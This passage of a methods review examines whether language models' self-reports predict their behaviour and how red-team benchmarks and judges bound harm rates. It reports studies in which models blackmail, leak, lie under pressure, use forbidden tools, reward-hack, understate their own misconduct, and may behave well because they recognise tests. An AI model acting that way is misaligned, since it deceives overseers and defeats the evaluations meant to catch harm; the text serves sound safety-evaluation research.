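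On the four requests written to test guardedness, which include the fake licence and a question about magic mushrooms as a treatment for depression, the correlation with self-report is .35 (interval −.05 to .62), and it is positive for each request. Contreras treats this as a hypothesis for later work, because the typical model has only seven ratings on these requests and the result does not hold after correcting for testing five scales. The best-supported null therefore concerns a general impression of holding back. It remains open whether models can report how cautious they are when caution is called for, though the little evidence available suggests they can.

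The corresponding correlation for responsiveness, measured on four requests, is −.42, with an interval that excludes zero. This result is not credible because the ratings on those requests have an estimated reliability of −.01, and scores that contain only noise should correlate with other measures only by chance.

### Verbosity, the exception

The observed correlation for verbosity is .40, which is 71% of the maximum possible given the noise in the ratings. When Contreras computed the correlation separately for each of the 20 requests, it was positive for 13 of them, and the average of .22 was statistically significant. However, the main interval includes zero, and the corrected interval extends from a moderate negative correlation to values above 1, which are impossible.

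One model also strongly affects the correlation with human ratings. GPT-5.4 Nano describes itself as 3.72 standard deviations less verbose than the average model, and people also rated it the least verbose, at 1.77 standard deviations below average. A correlation is the average product of such paired values, so this model alone contributes 3.72 × 1.77 ÷ 24, or about .27. The scale itself changes considerably when Contreras removes OpenAI's four models from the factor analysis. When one developer is dropped at a time, the correlation with human ratings ranges from .20 to .47.

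Verbosity is also the easiest scale to check without raters, because software can count words. Self-reported verbosity correlates at only .12 with words per response, with an interval from −.23 to .47. It correlates at .35 with offers to continue, such as asking whether the user would like more. If self-reported verbosity is accurate about anything, it may be the habit of adding extras rather than the length of answers. A model that tends to agree with any statement would score high on both verbosity and boldness, because these scales retained few reverse-worded items.

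### When the judge agrees with the questionnaire

The conclusion about responsiveness depends on whether judge models or people do the rating. Self-report correlates at .53 (interval .32 to .72) with the judge models' ratings and at .18 with the human ratings. The judge and human ratings correlate at .59. The difference between the .53 and .18 correlations is significant in a direct test (p = .042), but would not be after correction for five scales.

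Unequal noise could produce part of this gap. The judges rated all 100 responses from each model, while people rated between 7 and 19, so the judges' averages should be more reliable and correlate more strongly with any measure they are truly related to. The direct test compares the observed correlations without accounting for this, but Contreras also used a test that does. If a single underlying quality explained all three measures, the correlation between self-report and human ratings should be at least the product of the other two correlations, which is .32 on the unrounded figures. The observed .18 is lower, but the interval for the shortfall includes zero, so bias shared by judges and questionnaires is a plausible but unestablished explanation.

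Contreras suggests that training may have given judges and tested models the same idea of how a helpful assistant sounds. Such a bias would be hard to remove. Controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks raised the correlation between self-reports and judges' scores from .53 to .67. A study that scores behaviour with a language model should therefore check some of the scores against human ratings before it reports that self-reports predict behaviour.

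### When self-reports do predict behaviour

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) found much stronger correlations by asking about a specific action shortly before the model had to take it. Their questionnaire follows the Theory of Planned Behavior, under which people's intention to do a specific thing predicts whether they do it. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47, while correlations for broad personality traits rarely exceed .20.

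The researchers tested eleven models on four tasks. In a card game, the models chose how many cards to turn over at the risk of a penalty. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had them answer a moral dilemma, see a conflicting opinion and answer again. In an honesty task, the models twice reported their confidence in factual answers. The last task measured implicit bias by how models matched words with stereotyped groups. For each task, the questionnaire covered one of two policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains in the card game. Each policy was run with 27 combinations of temperature, seed and system prompt, so every model had 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per task.

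Kocielnik and colleagues correlated these pairs within each model, then averaged the correlations across models. In the table, positive values mean that stronger endorsement of a policy went with behaviour closer to it. Endorsement means the model's attitude to the policy in the honesty row and its stated intention in the other rows. The last column shows whether, in matched runs, a larger difference in endorsement between the two policies went with a larger difference in behaviour.

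| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Matched runs, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .46 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | Policies are not opposites |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .16 |

Self-reports predicted behaviour in three tasks when the questionnaire was still in the conversation. The Big Five, given under the same conditions, reached at most .07 on those tasks. When the questionnaire and the tasks were in separate conversations, self-reports still predicted honesty but no longer predicted sycophancy, and the average relation across tasks stayed clearly positive in only two of the 11 models. Giving the models a character to play made their self-reports more consistent between conversations but did not restore the relation in any of the other nine.

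In the sycophancy test, the questionnaire changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. Several models almost never gave in to the conflicting opinion after questions about independent judgment, but gave in most of the time without those questions in view. For Qwen3 235B, sycophantic behaviour in the two set-ups correlated at −.96. Noise cannot produce a strong negative correlation, so the result does not look like a loss of precision. A developer who wants to anticipate behaviour in deployment should therefore use separate conversations.

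The matched runs also cast doubt on the averages, because a correlation over 54 pairs can come largely from the difference between two policies. Suppose a model endorses unbiased sorting more than fast, intuitive sorting, but its answers are equally stereotyped under both policies. Its behaviour then fits the policy it endorses less, which by itself gives a negative correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues interpret the −.59 by analogy with people whose effort to suppress a bias backfires, but the matched value of .16 fits this simpler explanation at least as well. The card game has the best support in the last column, although its correlation in the first column is the weakest of the positive ones.

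### Checks before accepting a null

Before concluding that the Big Five do not predict behaviour, Kocielnik and colleagues checked whether their data could have shown a relation. For the self-reports, they computed how much of the scale the scores used and what percentage of scores lay within 0.5% of either end. For both self-reports and behaviour, they measured how consistently the scores ranked the models, using an intraclass correlation (ICC), and what share of the variance was between models. Many studies that report null results include none of these checks.

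The Big Five scores had no floor or ceiling in the main comparison, and their ICCs ranged from .83 to .96. Under the policy of independent judgment, however, 99.7% of sycophancy results were at the floor and the ICC was about zero, so no questionnaire could have predicted differences there. Under the opposite policy, sycophantic behaviour covered the whole scale. Openness scores also hit a ceiling when the models played characters, with 48.2% at the maximum.

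These checks rule out some explanations but do not fully address the claim. An ICC of .96 shows that the Big Five scores distinguish models from one another, but the null concerns changes within each model between settings. A scale can distinguish models very well and still capture only noise within each model, as the within-model reliabilities in Contreras illustrate. Repeating the questionnaire in each setting would test the null directly by showing whether the differences between settings recur.

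Kocielnik and colleagues also argue that the Big Five scales were reliable, with an average alpha of .79 to .86, but those values come from the runs in which models played characters. In the runs that produced the null, average alphas ranged from .24 to .72, partly because GPT-4o mini gave nearly constant answers. This mismatch probably doesn't change the conclusion. Even with a reliability of .24 and error-free behaviour scores, correcting the observed correlation of .07 for unreliability gives only .14. However, alpha does not measure whether changes between settings recur.

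The results between models are less clear. Models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks in the card game, with a standardised coefficient of .63 (p = .003), while openness was strongly related to implicit bias, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. These are two of eight trait and task combinations, and they rest on 11 models, so they are weak evidence for any particular trait. Still, they mean that the failure of the Big Five within models is weak evidence about whether the same traits could rank models, a question Contreras studied with a different questionnaire.

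### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

A model can repeat an answer because the options stay in the same order, so a repeatable answer is not necessarily meaningful. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established human tests of sexism, racism and moral values. They rephrased the items, changed the punctuation at the end of the prompt, and reversed the order of the answer options, then counted how many answers stayed the same. Consistency was acceptable after small changes in wording and punctuation but dropped significantly when the options were reversed, especially for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

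For example, a model that always chooses the first option will appear to strongly disagree with every statement in one version and strongly agree when the options are reversed, but it will give the same answers each time either version is repeated. Agreement can also be high just because nearly all the answers are the same, as with the risk ratings of treatment plans.

Jung and colleagues compared scores on each test with behaviour in a realistic task. They looked for gender stereotypes in reference letters, for differences between the neighbourhoods that models recommended to Black and white users, and for moral values in advice on everyday dilemmas. None of the tests predicted the corresponding behaviour, and for sexism and racism some correlations were negative, ranging from weak to strong. The tests did relate to one another roughly as theory predicts, so researchers who checked only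 that could have called them valid.

Independent measurement error does not reverse the expected sign of a correlation, so low reliability alone is a poor explanation for the strong negative correlations. They could still be due to chance. With 17 models, a correlation must reach about .48 in either direction to be significant, and many of the models are closely related, including four versions of Gemma 3 and four of Qwen 2.5. If the negative correlations are real, choosing the model with the least sexist or racist answers would tend to select one that behaves worse.

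## Models predicting their own misconduct: when the behaviour never occurs

Researchers can also skip traits and ask a model how often it would do something harmful in a particular situation. Accurate answers would help developers anticipate behaviour in situations that are too expensive or dangerous to stage. But if a model never does the harmful thing, its behaviour has no variation for the answers to predict. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran into this problem while comparing 15 ways of predicting behaviour on nine evaluations. Their 12 entries were six small and mid-size models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these three tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

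### A condition, a rate and a prediction

In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is one subject from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The model answers 20 questions in that subject, and after each correct answer a user insists that a different option is right. The measured rate is the share of correct answers that the model then changes. To get the prediction, the researchers describe the situation to the model and ask how many times out of 100 it would change its answer. They do this for 23 subjects and correlate the predictions with the measured rates.

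The correlation therefore compares situations within one model rather than different models, and reliability here means the share of variance in the rates that reflects stable differences between conditions. The overall level of the predictions doesn't affect the correlation. A model could understate every rate by 30 points and still reach a correlation of 1, as long as its predictions are higher for the subjects in which it gives in more often.

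Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject. A constant prediction has no correlation with anything, and Blandfort and Pawar score it as zero because it gives no information about where the risk is higher. When Llama saw the exact questions and made a prediction for each, the correlation was .20. The other models' average rates, which require no answers from Llama, gave a correlation of .37.

### Knowledge of the model or of AI in general

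Blandfort and Pawar could score 93 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, which they call cells. Self-reports based on a description of the situation correlated with behaviour at .04 on average. Showing the model the exact items raised this to .24. Showing it the same items but asking about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about itself gave a correlation of .28. The paired difference between these last two versions is −.03, with a 95% interval from −.10 to .03.

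The table gives the correlations for both versions of the question with the items shown. The last column uses the other models' average measured rates as the prediction.

| Evaluation | What the rate measures | Conditions | Models scored | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents | Other models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer | 23 | 12 | .37 | .43 | .67 |
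| Capability | Answering correctly | 23 | 12 | .43 | .40 | .83 |
| Reward hacking | Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | 23 | 12 | .29 | .38 | .89 |
| DiscrimEval | Difference in favourable decisions between demographic groups | 33 | 7 | .26 | .26 | .31 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 9 | 12 | .20 | .37 | .73 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 10 | 9 | .06 | .43 | .46 |
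| τ² policy | Making forbidden changes to airline bookings | 7 | 11 | .11 | −.09 | −.09 |
| τ² transfer | Handing the customer to a human | 7 | 11 | .22 | .02 | .38 |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | 24 | 7 | .18 | .27 | .30 |

The question about AI agents does slightly better only because of PropensityBench, without which both versions would average .26. Other checks also suggest that a model's answers reflect little knowledge of that particular model. Each model's item-by-item predictions matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (.25 against .27), and the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (.35 against .24).

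On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave, plus a favourable bias. That conclusion depends on whether the measured rates were precise and varied enough for anyone to predict.

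### How to simulate a noise ceiling

Neuroscientists use noise ceilings, the highest correlations that a perfect predictor could reach, to judge models of brain activity. Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, describe one method that simulates noise-free responses, adds measurement noise and correlates the two. Another method correlates two halves of the real data. Blandfort and Pawar combine elements of both for each cell:

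1. They take the measured rate in every condition and the number of samples behind it, for example 6 out of 20.
2. They treat the measured rate as the true probability and simulate a new set of 20 outcomes. Doing this twice for every condition gives two simulated sets of rates.
3. They correlate the two sets across conditions and average the result over 300 simulated pairs, which estimates the reliability of the rates.
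4. They take the square root of the reliability, which is the noise ceiling.

The square root follows from Spearman's attenuation formula. A perfect predictor has a reliability of 1, so only the noise in the measured rates lowers the correlation. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) repeats a warning that some researchers use the reliability itself as the maximum correlation. With a reliability of .50, the maximum is .71, so a correlation of .24 is 34% of the maximum. Dividing by .50 instead would give 48% and make the predictor look better than it is.

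Dividing a correlation by its ceiling puts cells with different amounts of noise on a common scale. The median result was .00 for self-reports, .27 for predictions with the items shown and .69 for other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar decided in advance to exclude cells with a reliability below .50, where noise accounts for more of the variance than real differences do. Every remaining cell therefore has a ceiling of at least .71, so the division can raise a correlation by at most 41%. If the ceilings are accurate, noise in the measured rates cannot explain why the correlation for self-reports was only .04.

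However, the ceilings are probably too high for some cells. The measured rates already contain noise, and the simulation, as the appendix describes it, treats this noise as real differences between conditions. One of the methods Maier and colleagues analyse instead begins by subtracting the noise variance from the observed variance.

Suppose a model's true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across subjects, and the noise also has a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured rates then have a variance of 100 + 100 = 200, so their reliability is 100/200, or .50. The simulation treats all 200 as true variance and adds another 100 of noise, which gives a reliability of 200/300, or .67. If the subjects don't truly differ at all, the measured variance is 100, all of it noise, and the simulation still gives 100/200, or .50. This equals the threshold, so perhaps half of the cells with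 no real differences would pass.

The correlations in the table provide a check that doesn't depend on the simulation. By the attenuation formula, the reliability of the measured rates must be at least the square of any method's true correlation with them. The correlations for other models' behaviour therefore imply an average reliability of at least .79 for reward hacking, .69 for capability, .53 for MASK and .45 for sycophancy. On agentic misalignment, Blandfort and Pawar also measured each model in new scenarios generated from the description, and the results correlated at .56 with behaviour in the original ones. Behaviour on these five evaluations therefore varied in ways that could be predicted, but the self-reports, with correlations from .02 to .19, predicted little of that variation. There is no such evidence of predictable variation for τ² policy, because none of the 15 methods had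 a correlation above .24.

### Cells without any misconduct

Of the 15 cells that Blandfort and Pawar set aside, nine had a rate of zero in every condition. The correlation is undefined in these cells because the rate doesn't vary, so there is no order of conditions for a prediction to get right or wrong.

Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning never used a forbidden tool in the ten test conditions of PropensityBench. GPT-5.4 Nano, as well as Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning, did nothing harmful in 20 samples of each of the 24 agentic misalignment conditions. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning made no forbidden changes in the seven τ² policy conditions.

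The other six cells did vary, with standard deviations from 11 to 19 points, but their reliability was below .50. Five are from DiscrimEval and one is from τ² transfer. DiscrimEval is prone to low reliability because it scores the difference between two rates. With 50 samples per group and rates near 50%, sampling noise alone gives the difference a standard deviation of √(2 × .25 ÷ 50), or 10 points.

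More samples would solve the problem in these six cells, since 200 per group would halve the noise to 5 points. In the nine cells without misconduct, more samples help only if the behaviour does occasionally occur, and a researcher may need a great many to find out where it occurs more often. Scenarios that put more pressure on the model are more promising, although they change what the evaluation measures.

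Reporting only "15 cells excluded" would hide the fact that six cells are missing because the researchers' measurements were too noisy, and the other nine because of how the models behaved.

### What disappears with the best-behaved models

Seven of the nine cells without misconduct belong to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. In agentic misalignment, DeepSeek V4 Pro is the only frontier model left, so the averages for blackmail and leaks describe models that do these things at least sometimes. Blandfort and Pawar point out that their filter uses only measured behaviour, so it can't favour one prediction method over another. But it selects the models with worse behaviour, and the null finding on these evaluations applies to those models.

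This also limits the study's comparison of frontier models with smaller ones. Blandfort and Pawar based that comparison on only four evaluations with short exchanges, where no model was at the floor. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour was .02 higher for frontier models, with an interval from −.12 to .17. Because the interval extends above .05, which they had chosen in advance as the largest negligible difference, they report finding no improvement but do not claim that the two groups are equivalent.

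On PropensityBench, every model predicted that it would misbehave 0% of the time in every condition. This was correct for the three entries where the researchers observed no misconduct, but far too low for the nine scored entries, where the rate averaged 42%. The correlation analysis scores the wrong predictions as zero and excludes the correct ones, so a model that truthfully says it would never use the forbidden tool can't improve the average for self-reports.

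The study's figures for how much models understate their misconduct cover only the scored cells, so the floor affects these figures too. On PropensityBench, self-reports were 42 points too low on average. Including the three entries that correctly predicted zero would reduce this to 32. On agentic misalignment, the gap would shrink from 33 points to 19 if all five excluded entries also predicted zero. The average over all evaluations would change less, from 19 points to about 17, because most cells have no floor.

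Including these cells with a correlation of zero would be no better, since it would count a well-behaved model's correct answer as ignorance. A separate table could compare the predicted and observed levels for these cells. That would not make self-reports on PropensityBench reliable, though, because a developer who gets the answer 0% can't tell whether it comes from a model that never misused a tool or from one that did so in 42% of cases. Blandfort and Pawar's advice not to take "I would not" as reassurance therefore still holds for this evaluation, although some of the denials were accurate.

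Self-reports do distinguish between models in some other settings. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that develops after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 to become misaligned and then trained them back. The misaligned versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original and realigned versions did. This is a different task, because a model can roughly rate its general harmfulness without knowing in which situations it misbehaves. The training also created large differences in behaviour, which makes a relation between self-reports and behaviour easier to detect.

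Some frontier models may recognise the artificial scenarios as tests and behave well for that reason. Blandfort and Pawar could not detect this, so a model that never misbehaved in the evaluation may still misbehave in use.

### How much behaviour is specific to a model

A model can show knowledge of itself only where its behaviour differs from that of other models. If all models find the same subjects difficult, a general description of AI systems predicts each of them well, and even perfect self-knowledge adds almost nothing. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there is to add as

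model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' mean rates ÷ noise ceiling)²

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates how strongly the model's true rates correlate with the average of the other models' rates. Squaring this estimate gives the share of the variance in the model's true rates that the other models' average explains, and the rest is specific to the model.

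The share is about .04 for capability and .10 for reward hacking. It rises to .62 for PropensityBench, .69 for τ² transfer, .76 for DiscrimEval and .97 for τ² policy. Other models' capability rates already correlate with a model's own at .83, so if the ceiling is .85, a model with perfect knowledge of itself could improve on that correlation by only .02. A null finding on capability is therefore very weak evidence about whether models know themselves.

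A null finding should be more informative when the model-specific share is large. But the estimate of .97 comes from a correlation of −.09 with the other models' rates, and noise can produce a correlation near zero as easily as a real difference between the model and the others can. The formula relies on the ceiling to distinguish the two. In the worked example with a true reliability of .50, a model whose true rates match the others' average perfectly would correlate with it at .71. With the simulated ceiling of .82, the formula would give a model-specific share of 1 − (.71 ÷ .82)², or .25, when the correct answer is zero.

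The risk is greatest for τ² policy, where each rate comes from eight conversations. If the true rate is 25%, noise gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A null finding should be most informative for τ² policy, but because of this noise, τ² policy also provides the least evidence that anything was predictable.

For capability, a bias runs in the other direction. All models answer the same 20 questions per subject, so an unusually hard selection lowers every model's rate. The simulation treats this shared change as noise, but it raises the correlation between models, which makes the model-specific share look too small. Blandfort and Pawar use the shares only to rank the evaluations and caution that the values depend on the pool of models and the estimated ceilings.

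On both τ² evaluations, asking about the model itself predicted behaviour better than asking about AI agents, by .20 each time. But other models' answers about themselves predicted the model's behaviour about equally well (.24 and .21, against .11 and .22 for the model's own), so this advantage may not mean that models know something about themselves, even if these evaluations leave the most room to show it. The models also had to predict behaviour from the opening of a long conversation, so a low correlation may partly reflect how hard it is to foresee the rest.

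### Noise in the predictions

Unstable predictions could also produce a null finding. Blandfort and Pawar checked this by comparing halves of the repeated predictions and found a reliability between .80 and .95. Even at .80, noise in the predictions would lower a correlation by only 11%.

However, reliability is undefined when answers never vary. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, self-reports were constant in 29% of cells, and 72% of individual answers were exactly zero. If constant answers are about as common in the main results, the average reliability of .04 would correspond to about .06 in the cells where answers varied, which is still very low.

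Models that deny they would misbehave might still be able to predict when they would. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations was more likely to make them misbehave, a question that doesn't allow a flat denial. The correlation between answers and behaviour rose to .22 on average and .21 on PropensityBench. But answers to a plain question about AI agents in general had a correlation of .26 on PropensityBench, so this improvement doesn't require self-knowledge.

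The researchers also used the list experiment, a method from surveys on sensitive topics. The model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in, and the researchers compare the counts for lists with and without the harmful behaviour. On four evaluations with the smaller models, the resulting estimates correlated with behaviour at .00, with an interval from −.09 to .10. Underreporting of misconduct is therefore unlikely to have hidden a strong relation between predictions and behaviour, at least for these models.

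### Seven to 33 conditions

Each correlation is calculated from only 7 to 33 test conditions. To be statistically significant, a correlation must reach about .75 with seven conditions and about .34 with 33, so the result for a single cell (one model on one evaluation) means little. The averages over 93 cells are much more precise.

The study's smaller results are unstable. For example, on the development conditions, Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions fitted their own behaviour better than other models' behaviour by .21 on PropensityBench and .17 on capability. Before scoring the test conditions, they recorded a prediction that this pattern would recur, but the advantages there were −.11 and .03. Of the 13 outcomes they specified in advance, nine held, one held partly and three did not.

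The intervals around the averages treat the cells as independent, which they are not. Three of the evaluations use the same 23 MMLU subjects and supply 36 of the 93 cells, and three of the models appear twice. The interval for the difference between asking a model about itself and asking it about AI agents (−.10 to .03) is therefore probably too narrow. Its upper end is just below the margin of .05, so a somewhat wider interval would no longer rule out an advantage of that size.

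## Few or no harmful outcomes: a red-team benchmark and a biology trial

If a model never misbehaves in a test, researchers have nothing to correlate, but they can still estimate an upper limit on how common misconduct is. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 red-team prompts (prompts written to provoke harm) in AdvBench, one of the two collections that Larsen used to test refusals. The conclusions researchers can draw from this result depend on how rare the harm is, how much the prompts overlap, and how many harmful answers the judge catches.

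### What no harm in 520 prompts rules out

If the model answers a proportion p of such prompts harmfully, and the prompts are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no harm in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − .05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of .05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58%, and the exact formula gives 0.57%, or one harmful answer in 174. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of getting no harmful answers in 520 prompts would be less than 5%.

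Whether 0.57% is low enough depends on the harm and the number of users. A service that receives a million such prompts could still give up to about 5,700 harmful answers.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, studies how far a clean result should shift belief between two possible harm rates. (Kaur works in the research group of APIsec, a security company.) If p₁ is the higher rate and p₀ the lower one, the likelihood ratio is

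[(1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀)]^n

The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean result under the higher rate divided by its chance under the lower rate. Multiplying the earlier odds on the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result on 520 prompts has a 59% chance under the higher rate and a 77% chance under the lower, so the ratio is 0.59/0.77, or about 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%.

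Kaur compares each rate with half that rate because a 50% reduction is the improvement safety reports most often claim. The small difference between the two rates only partly explains the weak result. Even if the alternative is a model that never gives a harmful answer, the ratio for a rate of 0.1% is .59.

The table applies Kaur's formula to other rates. Ratios below 1 favour the lower rate, and ratios above 1 favour the higher one.

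| Rates compared | Ratio after no harm in 520 | Ratio after one harm in 520 | Clean answers needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | .07 | .15 | 138 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | .27 | .54 | 277 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | .59 | 1.19 | 693 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | .77 | 1.54 | 1,386 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | .97 | 1.95 | 13,862 |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | 1.00 | 1.99 | 138,629 |

Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the largest feasible benchmark. Even that many clean answers can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, a clean result must reduce the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. No feasible benchmark can do this if the higher rate is below about 0.009%.

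Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, and the limit would change with the budget. A clean result below the limit still has some value, since 100,000 clean answers would put an upper bound of 0.003% on the rate. Those answers couldn't, however, distinguish a rate of 0.001% from one of 0.0005%.

### When a clean result outweighs one failure

If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer is stronger evidence than a clean result. It multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 1.54, while a clean result divides them by 1.30. If the rates are 0.2% and 0.1%, a clean result is stronger evidence, because a model with a rate of 0.2% should produce about one harmful answer in 520. A clean result then divides the odds by 1.68, while one harmful answer multiplies them by 1.19. The two results are equally strong when the higher rate is about 0.13% and the lower rate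 is half that.

Kaur also reports that at a rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But both results then favour the lower rate, because a model with a rate of 1% should produce about five harmful answers, and even a single one suggests a lower rate. Kaur acknowledges that one failure favours the lower rate whenever the higher rate is above about 0.27%. So with 520 prompts, the two results favour different rates and the clean one carries more evidence only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

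A failure that researchers can reproduce also shows that the model can give the harmful answer, a possibility that no number of harmless answers can rule out. If even one harmful answer would be unacceptable, that failure is decisive regardless of the failure rate.

The same formula covers red teams that adapt their attacks to the model's responses, if p₁ and p₀ are the chances that a whole campaign finds harm in an unsafe model and in an acceptable one. Kaur gives an invented example in which these chances are 90% and 10%. One campaign that finds nothing then gives a ratio of .11. Reaching the same ratio would take about 4,400 clean answers at a rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing is much weaker evidence, with a ratio of .67. An attack with a high success rate is therefore informative only if it succeeds much less often against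 acceptable models. If an expert tries a hundred prompts within one campaign, they count as a single trial, because each depends on the response to the one before.

### Similar prompts count for less

The formula for the upper bound treats every prompt as a separate trial. But benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template or rephrase the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

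design effect = 1 + (prompts per topic − 1) × correlation within topics

and divide the number of prompts by it. As a worked example, suppose the 520 prompts cover 52 topics with ten prompts each, and the correlation within topics is .3. The design effect is 3.7, which leaves about 141 effective prompts and raises the upper bound from 0.57% to about 2.1%.

Kaur cautions that the effective number is only an approximation, because the design effect corrects the variance of an average, whereas the bound depends on the chance of seeing no harm. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each topic has its own harm rate and these rates follow a beta distribution. For the same 52 topics and correlation, this model gives a bound of about 1.3%. The 2.1% bound is close to the worst case for a correlation of .3, in which a few topics produce several harmful answers each and the others produce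 none. Researchers can't tell from a clean run which bound is nearer the truth, because they can't see how failures cluster when there are none. They have to estimate the correlation from other models or from a harder version of the test.

The choice of what to count matters for the same reason. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for AI evaluation, reports no false admissions among 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-admission rate. Splitting the same results by component and test regime gives 54 units and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its safety conclusion on the 13.9% limit.

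Repeated answers to one prompt are also related. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't work out the rate per response, the rate that matters to users.

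In the extreme case, a model recognises the test and behaves well throughout, so all 520 answers depend on one decision and more prompts would add no information. Even if the model doesn't recognise the test, the bound applies only to prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Since those queries come from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

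### Harmful answers that the judge misses

A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the judge's results to the true harm rate by

share flagged = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × true harm rate

If the judge raises no false alarms, the true rate of harmful answers is the share flagged divided by the judge's sensitivity. If the judge catches 70% of harmful answers, the bound for 520 independent prompts rises from 0.57% to about 0.82%, and the likelihood ratio in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05% weakens from .77 to .83. If the prompts also cluster into 52 topics as above, the design-effect approximation gives a bound that ranges from about 2.4%, if the judge's misses are scattered at random, to about 3.0%, if it misses whole topics.

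After a clean result, we can reasonably assume that the judge raises almost no false alarms, because a judge that flagged even 2% of safe answers would have flagged about ten of the 520. But a judge that rarely raises false alarms may miss more harm. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of refusals by audio-language models, the judge missed only 3 of the 186 responses that people had labelled unsafe, but it flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones. At that rate, it would flag about 71 of 520 safe answers, so it would almost never produce a clean result.

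FAR.AI tests how well models' safeguards resist attempts to get around them. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used a judge with the opposite tendency. In a check against 600 responses labelled by people, the judge missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. In biology, it missed 21 of 61 harmful responses (34%) and flagged none of the 19 safe ones. A sensitivity of 66% would raise the bound for 520 clean answers to about 0.88%. The 95% interval for the share missed extends to 47%, which would raise the bound to about 1.1%.

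Missed harms have a larger effect when a study counts only attacks that pass a threshold. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a subject area, and they found no universal attack against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If the judge missed 34% of harmful biology answers in every attack, an attack that worked every time would score only about 66% and would not count as universal. The judge must miss fewer harmful answers on some attacks, because the researchers found universal biology attacks against an older model, Grok 4.3. They acknowledge that they may have missed some universal attacks and caution that finding none does not guarantee security.

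When the judge does flag a few answers, uncertainty about false alarms becomes the bigger problem. Feng and colleagues estimate both of the judge's error rates from a small set of human labels, and their test accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. Suppose researchers want to show that a harm rate is below 1%, and the judge flags 2% of 300 responses that people labeled safe. The standard error of that false-alarm rate is 0.8 percentage points, almost as large as the 1% harm rate they want to rule out.

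A sensitivity measured on one set of responses may also not apply to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges perform worse under jailbreak attacks or on responses from different models. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the responses could raise the share of missed harms by up to 24 percentage points. If this reduced a sensitivity of 70% to 46%, the bound for 520 clean answers would be about 1.2%. The human-labelled responses should therefore come from the model under test, or from models that write similarly. If the model gave no harmful answers, researchers have to get the examples needed to measure sensitivity from another version of it or from another model.

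### A biology trial with nine successes

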